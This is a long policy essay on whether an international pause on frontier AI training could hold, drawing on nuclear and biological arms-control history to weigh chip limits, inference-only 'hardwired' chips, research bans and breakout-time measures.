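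Khrushchev also wanted to keep inspectors out because, as he wrote in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This is the conflict between assurance and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Khrushchev was also right that the Americans wanted more than seismic data, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

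In August 1962, according to the IAEA, the United States and Britain proposed either a ban on all nuclear tests, with on-site inspections, or a ban on all but underground tests, without inspections. The treaty they signed with the Soviet Union in August 1963 followed the second proposal. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted it on conditions that covered further testing and better monitoring.

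The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere and made underground tests routine. France and China refused to sign and carried out 73 atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980. The treaty is still in force after more than sixty years. Seismology has since improved, and monitors can now detect underground explosions above one kiloton with high probability. In 1996 all five countries signed a ban on every kind of nuclear test. Better instruments had removed most of the technical objection to that ban, but it has never entered into force.

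### A biological ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Nobody could verify this by counting because, as War on the Rocks notes, the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The convention therefore banned all of these activities but provided no routine way to check compliance.

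The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971. The existing programme had lacked direction, and according to one of its scientists, the military had considered closing it. Then Western biologists learned to recombine DNA. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist with access to the Soviet leadership, saw that his country was falling behind in biology and that its rulers would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines.

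The Soviet government also distrusted the United States. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and journalists watched the destruction of the stocks. In 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still secretly working on biological weapons. Anyone who believed this would have seen little reason to expose the Soviet violation.

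Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts 47 facilities in the non-military part of the programme and another five under the defence ministry. It cites Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, who estimated that some 70,000 people worked on biological weapons, about 40,000 of them in Biopreparat. By 1987 the complex could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to. The staff figures come from one defector and include many technicians and support workers, but the programme would still have been vast with far fewer people.

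The first serious clue came in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many outside scientists found this plausible. The real scale of the weapons programme became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. He revealed an effort ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek defected in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

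The first defection came seventeen years after the convention was signed. Treating that as one discovery in seventeen years gives a rate of about 0.06 a year, close to the 0.05 used in the earlier model for efficiency research on a few chips. By this estimate, a project with tens of thousands of staff was about as hard to expose as the very small one in the model. The comparison is crude, since the Soviet Union was a closed country and Western governments had suspicions from 1979. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a large secret project will soon produce an informant. The institutes were visible but some of the work inside them was secret, as it would be in an AI company that did forbidden research alongside permitted work.

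The convention remains in force, with nearly 190 members. They tried to add a verification system in the 1990s and gave up in 2001.

### How well the patterns stand up

Under the naval, missile and testing agreements, states kept to the limits on visible things and competed in what was left unrestricted. It is less certain that the limits caused this shift. The United States developed MIRVs before it froze its launchers, and Britain had settled on seventy cruisers before it signed the Washington Naval Treaty. Both would probably have gone ahead without a treaty. The limits most clearly affected design, since navies built so many cruisers at exactly the maximum permitted size. Efficiency research, like MIRVs in 1972, is already advancing fast, so the designers of a chip freeze that left it unrestricted would have to account for its progress whether or not the freeze sped it up.

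The history of MIRVs also shows that governments sometimes have other reasons for leaving a technology out of a treaty besides the difficulty of verification. A state that leads in a technology has a strong incentive to claim that limits on it can't be verified. If the United States thought its researchers were better than China's at getting more from each chip, it might demand laboratory inspections that it knew China would refuse, and then sign a treaty that limited only hardware.

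A partial limit can still be worth having. *SALT Treaties*, like other critics, says that the growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of SALT. Defenders reply, as the 1972 briefing notes did, that the agreement should be compared with what would have happened without it. Before the freeze, the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Another five years at that rate would have added a thousand launchers, which would have carried well over 4,000 warheads at the four or five per launcher that the Soviet force later averaged. The freeze limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each, much as a freeze on chips would limit hardware but not the efficiency of AI software.

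The test ban is even easier to defend. Burr and Montford say it failed to stop the arms race, since the superpowers kept improving their weapons through underground tests, but was a significant success for public health. They cite a tentative American study from 2001 which found that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that fallout declined towards natural levels after the ban. The visible tests were harmful in themselves, so ending them was worthwhile even though the arms race continued. A chip freeze has no comparable side benefit, apart perhaps from lower electricity use.

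The evidence that states will break an unverified ban on a large scale comes mainly from the Soviet Union. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention appear to have kept it. In recent years the US government has accused only Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, though it has doubts about a few other countries. Nobody can be sure, because the convention produces little evidence either way, and the Soviet programme also looked much smaller than it was until somebody defected. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also observed a moratorium on nuclear testing for almost three years from 1958, with no treaty and no inspectors. It ended when the Soviet Union openly resumed testing.

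These examples are only moderately reassuring for a research freeze. Most governments had little use for biological weapons, and Nixon gave up the American ones before there was a treaty, so they lost little by complying. More efficient AI training is valuable to every developer and to any government that wants better AI. The Soviet case is probably closer, because a new technology had just raised the expected gain from cheating, and one violator among more than a hundred members was enough to create the largest biological weapons programme in history. If a single secret project could build a dangerous AI system, the agreement would fail even if everyone else complied.

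### Where the analogy with chips breaks down

MIRVs made each launcher more valuable, but warheads still needed launchers to reach another continent. Each missile could lift only so much weight, so a fixed number of launchers could deliver only a limited number of warheads. American planners who knew how many silos the Soviet Union had, and how large its missiles were, could work out the most warheads those missiles could carry.

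Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a given AI system needs, so a fixed limit on chips can end up permitting what it was meant to prevent, even if every party complies. This could also happen quickly. MIRVs multiplied warheads a little more than fourfold over several years, and if training efficiency tripled every year, it would grow by the same factor in about sixteen months. Physics limited how much a missile could lift. There must also be some minimum amount of computation that a dangerous model needs, but nobody knows what it is.

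The naval treaties come closer to this problem. Carrier aircraft sank several battleships in the Second World War, and battleship tonnage stopped being a good measure of naval power. But that change took about twenty years, by which time the treaties had expired, and the battleship's replacement, the aircraft carrier, was also a large ship that the negotiators had counted.

A secret improvement in training is also harder to observe than a new warhead. The Soviet Union could watch American missile tests from ships and with radar, so a ban on tests might have stopped MIRVs before either side deployed them. A developer can test many training methods indoors on a few chips. Only the rest would need a large training run in a monitored data centre, the nearest equivalent to a flight test.

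Nuclear arms control could tolerate more error than an AI freeze. Both superpowers already had enough warheads to destroy each other, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. War on the Rocks argues that some of these agreements rested on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, while a lead in AI might become a lasting monopoly.

A limit on silos did nothing to slow the engineers who designed warheads, but a freeze on chips would slow even the AI research it left unrestricted, because researchers need chips for their experiments. How much it would slow them depends on whether they can make do with small experiments, which is still unsettled. It would still make little sense to judge the freeze by whether the parties had kept to the permitted number of chips, which is how both sides judged SALT I. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal instead used breakout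 time, which in an AI freeze would shrink as methods improved.

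## Whether a regime that enforces only the hardware half would hold

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years by controlling chips. Three Berkeley researchers who worked on the paper, the economist Eichengreen, the statistician Fithian and the philosopher Holliday, also argued for the pause in an opinion article, published in English in Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. Their article does not call for a ban on efficiency research.

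### How the hardwired pause would work

The plan depends on a difference between training a model and using it (inference). During training, chips repeatedly calculate how each of the model's numbers should change and store the new values. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip must share its results with all the others before the next step begins, so tens of thousands of chips must work as one system. During inference, the numbers stay fixed, and a few chips can run a copy of the model.

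A designer can therefore make a chip that is good at inference and nearly useless for training. Holliday told Nautilus that such a chip would restrict some operations required for training, and its makers could also set it up to run only approved models. Under the pause, factories would switch from making training-capable chips to making these.

The most restrictive design builds one approved model into the circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a research design of this kind, and the company Taalas makes such chips. According to *AI baked into silicon*, Taalas changes only two of about 100 metal layers to put a different model on its chip, which takes roughly two months. Few buyers want a chip that runs one model while better models keep appearing, but a pause on new models would remove that objection.

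An advantage of these hardwired chips is that better training methods don't make them more useful to a violator, because nobody can change the model. With ordinary chips, even under a limit, a training method that is three times as efficient makes a cluster three times as useful for forbidden training.

More flexible inference chips give weaker protection. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before each update, and making those attempts is inference. A violator could run the attempts on legal chips and use a small hidden cluster for the updates. A lock that allows only approved models might prevent this, but Scher compares such locks to copy protection, which suggests they may not hold.

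Chips made before the pause would remain a danger until inference-only chips replaced them. Meanwhile, governments would register the old chips and check that nobody trained with them. Fithian, the statistician, expects most owners to comply because a business that buys $10 million of computers reports them to the tax authorities to claim the deduction. That is a good argument about American companies, but it doesn't apply to a government that hides its own purchases. The Mint article concedes that countries might not sustain a pause without a comprehensive enough census of chips.

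Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that nobody may be able to catch someone training a small model on one computer, but they are concerned with much larger violations. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. To go significantly beyond that model, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that they were using them for something else, such as profitable inference. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

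### How much progress a ten-year pause could tolerate

The Mint article doesn't say how fast efficiency could improve without ending the pause early, but the Astra run allows a rough estimate. Satellites can find clusters of about 10,000 chips fairly reliably. For a run that takes 100,000 chips today to need at least 10,000 after ten years, methods could improve only tenfold over the decade, or 1.26-fold a year. The limit is higher if inspectors can find smaller clusters or if a dangerous model would take more compute than Astra did:

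| Smallest cluster that inspectors can find | Highest tolerable yearly improvement, run of Astra's size | Highest tolerable yearly improvement, run ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 1.26-fold | 1.58-fold |
| 1,000 chips | 1.58-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 100 chips | 2.0-fold | 2.5-fold |

A violator who let the run last two years would need about a fifth as many chips, which lowers every figure in the table by about 15%.

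The more relevant estimates of recent progress, between 2.5-fold and tenfold a year, are at or above the top of this range. At 2.5-fold a year, a run of Astra's size would need about 10,000 chips after two and a half years and about 1,000 after five.

However, those estimates come from years in which research staff and chip supplies grew rapidly. The earlier rough calculation, which assumed that nobody joined the field after the freeze, gave a 35-fold improvement in ten years, or 1.43-fold a year. At that rate, a run of Astra's size would still need nearly 3,000 chips after a decade, and one ten times as large would need nearly 30,000. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if progress slows sharply once its inputs stop growing.

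The inference-only chips could keep progress going. Holliday says they would prevent a model from improving itself by training successors. But companies could still use the chips to run many AI agents, and agents already do part of the research at leading laboratories. An agent on a legal chip could propose a new training method, and someone with a few old chips could test it. To prevent this, governments would have to monitor what people asked the approved models to do, which would itself restrict research.

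Extra inference can also make an existing model more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level performance if its users run it with more compute, such as by sampling many answers or letting it reason for longer. The hardwired pause would make inference compute cheap and plentiful. Nobody knows how much extra inference can improve a fixed model, and Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

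### The case that hardware limits are not enough

Scher describes chip controls and research restrictions as the two pillars of a halt and says "neither would be sufficient on their own".

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett likewise thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. He also rates how easily governments could reverse each development that would weaken their control. He rates losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, and tampering with the devices that monitor chips as reversible. He rates both continued algorithmic progress and a new kind of AI that needs far less compute as "almost impossible" to reverse.

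This difference is a reason to restrict research from the start, even for someone who thinks hardware limits would probably be enough. If governments left research free and decided three years later that they had been wrong, they could still look for missing chips but couldn't withdraw published methods. But a research ban might bring surveillance and repression, whether or not it turned out to be necessary.

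"A few months" is probably too short for most versions of a hardware regime. If a dangerous model needed ten times more compute than a hidden cluster could supply, methods that improved 60-fold a year would close the gap in under seven months, but at 2.5-fold a year it would take two and a half years. A few months is more plausible if the first dangerous model is only slightly beyond today's best. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor, and such a model may be close. The hardwired pause, by contrast, aims to prevent models trained on a scale significantly beyond Astra's. Much of the disagreement between a few months and a decade is therefore about how far today's models are from dangerous ones.

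*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, suggests that the world may have lost the power to stop AI's advance, though it can still govern how people use AI. This claim is more convincing for published methods than for chips, because chips wear out and only a few factories make replacements.

### Open research or a ban that nobody can check

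Governments that could enforce only chip limits would still have to decide whether to ban efficiency research. They could leave it legal and open, so that everyone learned about improvements at about the same time, or ban it without being able to check whether others obeyed.

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a proposal this summer that resembles the open version but includes more verification. According to Semafor, *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause. Under the timetable described in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, they declare and count their chips, train only in audited clusters and make research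 transparent.

To compare open research with an unchecked ban, take a run that needs 100,000 chips at the start. Suppose that open research improves methods 2.5-fold a year and that a violator stays one year ahead of what others publish. Under a ban, public methods stand still. A small secret project might improve its own methods 1.4-fold a year, and a well-staffed state project twofold. These rates are illustrative. After five years, the picture would be:

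| Regime | Chips needed with public methods | Chips needed with the violator's methods | Violator's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open research | About 1,000 | About 400 | 2.5-fold |
| Ban, small secret project | 100,000 | About 19,000 | 5.4-fold |
| Ban, state project | 100,000 | About 3,100 | 32-fold |

Under the ban, even the state project needs more than seven times as many chips as a violator would under open research. If the main fear is that anyone builds a dangerous model, the ban is better. It would also keep the number of possible violators small, because few groups can hide thousands of chips, but many companies could hide 400.

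However, the state project's advantage over everyone who complied is far larger under the ban. If each government mainly fears that a rival will get ahead, open research is more stable, because a secret laboratory would gain only a small lead, so governments could tolerate some doubt about whether one existed. Governments could also see from published research how fast their safety margin was shrinking. Under a ban, they would have to guess, since honest researchers would have stopped publishing.

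Whether to ban efficiency research or leave it open depends on how fast open research would advance. If freezing chips slowed it to 1.4-fold a year by depriving researchers of large experiments, public methods would still require about 19,000 chips after five years, and there would be little reason to accept the suspicion that a ban creates. If AI agents kept open research moving at tenfold a year, a single chip would be enough after five years, and leaving research open would be hopeless. A ban would then be worth trying even if it failed to stop some governments, as long as it stopped the large companies, whose managers and investors have a lot to lose by breaking the law.

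A ban on research would also be hard to end well. If governments legalised research after five years, a violator could present its secret methods as new, and no one could tell how long it had been using them.

### Lowering the limits and removing old chips

As methods improve, governments can require owners to declare smaller clusters. Each reduction brings in more sites, and eventually hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses would have to admit inspectors. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 100 would gain about five years if methods improve 2.5-fold a year, and nearly fourteen if they improve 1.4-fold. Barnett thinks the approach would probably fail by the time a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, and it would probably fail earlier, when there were too many private sites to inspect.

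The parties would also have to negotiate each change to the limits. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could veto a reduction that would hurt its own companies more than the other's. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on a formula in advance, such as one that automatically cuts the limit whenever a public contest shows that training has become more efficient. Such a formula would rely on public evidence from open research, which a ban on efficiency research would suppress.

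Lowering the limit also doesn't affect models that developers have already trained. A model that was legal under last year's limit might turn out to be dangerous, and Barnett argues that nobody can prove to other states that every copy of it is gone. The weights of the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Governments would therefore have to lower the limit before a dangerous model became possible, using forecasts they know to be poor.

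Violators could spread training over many small clusters. Barnett mentions limiting the total memory of any unmonitored cluster as a countermeasure. Internet providers could also look for the data traffic that such training produces, though a competent violator might disguise it.

Governments could phase out old chips instead of searching for ever smaller clusters. This would reduce the number of chips anywhere that could do forbidden training. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, the world's 20 million frontier AI chips would be worth more than $600 billion. Replacing them as they wore out would cost much less than scrapping them, but would leave the risk in place for years.

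The phase-out would remove only declared chips, so a violator would keep the hidden ones. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year, a 1.25-fold annual improvement in methods would offset the loss, and a 2.5-fold improvement would make the hidden stock twice as useful every year. Chip failures therefore help inspectors only when efficiency research has nearly stopped.

Scientists who need to train models for other purposes would also lose their chips. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. The preserves would be few enough to watch closely, but they would keep people in practice at training models on good hardware, and a host government could seize the chips.

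A phase-out also helps when the agreement ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an agreement could cause very fast progress afterwards. If inference-only chips had replaced most of the old stock, developers would have to rebuild their hardware first. They would still have any methods invented during the pause, which could be a decade's worth if research had stayed open. In the paper's own model, an early pause can lower total risk even if progress later catches up, but only if the model assumes that risk grows no more than in proportion to the speed of progress.

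### Barring new methods from monitored clusters

Governments could also leave research legal but forbid anyone to use new methods on monitored chips. This would keep most of the visibility of open research but remove much of the commercial reason to do it, since a company gains little from a discovery it can't use. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly than under fully open research, and a government could do its own research without breaking the agreement.

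The rule would expose trade secrets to inspectors. It would also deprive legal developers of improvements unrelated to dangerous capabilities, such as a cheaper way to train a medical model.

Anyone with a hidden cluster could still read the new papers and use the methods, while companies that obeyed the rule could not use them. The rule is therefore most useful while dangerous training needs more chips than a violator could hide. Once it needs fewer, open publication would help violators do that training, and governments would have to switch to a ban after the useful papers were already out.

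### Limits set by breakout time

In the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. Producing that much from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of separation work. Each of Iran's basic centrifuges could do a little under one unit a year, and the deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. The deal also capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, because a country that starts with partly enriched material needs less time.

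The same calculation for AI divides the compute needed to train a dangerous model by the compute a country's training-capable chips could deliver in a year. If 100,000 chips trained Astra in five months, the run took about 42,000 chip-years. A country with a million such chips in declared data centres could in theory expel the inspectors and repeat the run in about two weeks. A model that needed ten times as much compute would take about five months.

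For a year's warning before a run ten times as large as Astra's, each country could therefore keep at most about 420,000 training-capable chips, roughly 2% of the present world stock. At 2.5-fold yearly progress, that limit would fall to about 4,300 in five years. Inspections alone can't provide this much warning while data centres are full of chips that can train. The phase-out could, because a violator would first have to make new training chips, and a wafer takes months to pass through a leading-edge fab. The delay would be longer if memory manufacturers had closed their high-bandwidth lines because hardwired chips didn't need them. This added warning time is perhaps the best argument for the hardwired pause.

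The Iran deal limited research as well as hardware. Iran was developing centrifuges that could each do several times as much work as its existing ones, and the negotiators limited its research on them for the same reason that MIRI's researchers want to limit research on training. Without those limits, Iran could have kept to the permitted number of machines while its breakout time shrank. The research limits were fairly manageable to inspect because testing a new centrifuge takes physical machines at a site inspectors can visit.

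Negotiators of an AI agreement would also lack a fixed target. Physics fixes the work needed to enrich uranium for a bomb, but the compute that a dangerous model needs is unknown and keeps falling. If negotiators' estimate of that compute were ten times too high, a promised year of warning would be about five weeks. Each side would have an incentive to argue for the estimate that let it keep more chips.

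President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits, and from 2019 Iran exceeded them step by step. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay proposing a similar design for AI, attributes the failure to political pressures largely unrelated to the design. It adds that the United States has had a far more hostile relationship with Iran than with China. This is a fair defence of using breakout time as a measure. But a year of warning is useful only if governments respond during that year, and this agreement ended because the government that had asked for the warning time withdrew.

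### States that stay outside

The hardwired pause assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has stopped. Fithian says that if either refused and openly kept expanding its AI industry, others could slow it down a lot, but imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one with it.

American export controls show what happens when a country denies chips to a large rival that has not agreed to any limits. After Washington tightened the rules in 2023, many Chinese developers rented computing power abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) reports that data centres will need an American licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese clients. The founder of a Chinese research firm expected this to put acute short-term pressure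 on model training, but Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Denying chips to a country outside the agreement can slow it, but also gives it a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which inspectors would have no right to enter.

An outsider may also be less dangerous once the leaders stop. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Following closely lets them train on the outputs of American models and adopt efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *How to pace the US frontier*, adding that if American companies slowed down, the algorithms and models that could be stolen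 from them would be worse.

If the members of an agreement publish their efficiency improvements, a country outside it can use them all without accepting any limit on chips. This is a reason to prefer a research ban to open research, since a ban that members mostly obeyed would deprive outsiders of this help even if nobody could verify compliance.

Drafting gives the leader some extra time, but less than a decade. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting companies to spending 15% of their compute on improving capabilities would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over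 China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He was answering Dario Amodei, who considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

*Agreements Have a Clock* supports part of Amodei's worry. In its model, rules that slow the leading country make that country less likely to cause a catastrophe, but they can raise the overall risk of one worldwide if the follower keeps racing.

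Smaller countries can't make their own chips, but they could stockpile them before the agreement began. A country with 10,000 chips like those that trained Astra would need about four years to repeat the run today, but only eight months after two years of efficiency improving 2.5-fold each year. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough for a few of these countries, but warns that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate with inspectors. Members would therefore need to stop chip sales to such countries early, because efficiency gains would keep increasing the value of any chips already there.

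### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

Better AI methods can weaken a hardware-only agreement without anyone breaking it, much as extra warheads weakened SALT I. This takes years, and governments would be able to follow it through open research. They could then tighten the limits or let the agreement lapse in an orderly way.

*Agreements Have a Clock* identifies a similar effect from hardware. If each country's compute keeps growing during a pause that both obey, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, even though neither side's models have become more capable. A fab freeze would stop this growth in chips, but better methods also raise effective compute. The paper concludes that an agreement between countries of equal capability holds only if the lead a violator would need for a decisive advantage is long enough.

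An agreement can also collapse within weeks if one party becomes convinced, even wrongly, that another is cheating. An unexplained jump in a model's performance or a defector's story that nobody can confirm might be enough. This is the greater danger under an unverified research ban, because a government accused of running a secret laboratory couldn't prove that it had none. Barnett notes that states may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes, which is a problem whether or not those programmes include forbidden work. He cites the American–Soviet START treaties as evidence that deeply distrustful states can accept intrusive inspections. However, START inspectors went to nuclear sites and couldn't search every laboratory in the country.

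Inference-only chips could prevent one kind of collapse. If governments stopped trusting the devices that monitor ordinary AI chips, Barnett says, they might as a last resort switch off the chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Everyone would then lose the economic benefits of existing AI. Governments wouldn't have to rely on such monitoring if the chips couldn't train models, but they would still have reason to worry about hidden old chips and secret research.

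The Mint article responds to the fear of cheating by noting that the parties are in a repeated game. A state that cheats may gain something immediately, but it could lose more later if the agreement breaks down. This deters cheating only if the state expects the agreement to last a long time. If the agreement is worth v to a state each year and the state expects it to last N more years, the state loses about N × v if it collapses. The loss is 10v with ten years left but only 2v with two years left, and by then better methods have probably made cheating more rewarding.

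A hardware-only regime can therefore collapse suddenly even if its limits lose their effect slowly. Governments that expect chip limits to become useless in two years have little reason to keep observing them, and each knows that the others can reason the same way. A pause with a fixed end date has the same weakness, because every party would want to be ready for the restart as that date approached. The repeated-game argument also assumes that a cheater will still need the others' cooperation afterwards. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive lead may not believe this.

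Nobody could say exactly when an eroding agreement had become useless because, as Barnett warns, researchers can't tell in advance what a model will be able to do or how many untracked chips are too many. If research stayed open, rival governments would at least be arguing about the same published results, but a ban would force each to rely on its own intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies have made serious errors about weapons programmes before, greatly underestimating the Soviet biological weapons programme and wrongly concluding that Iraq still had one.
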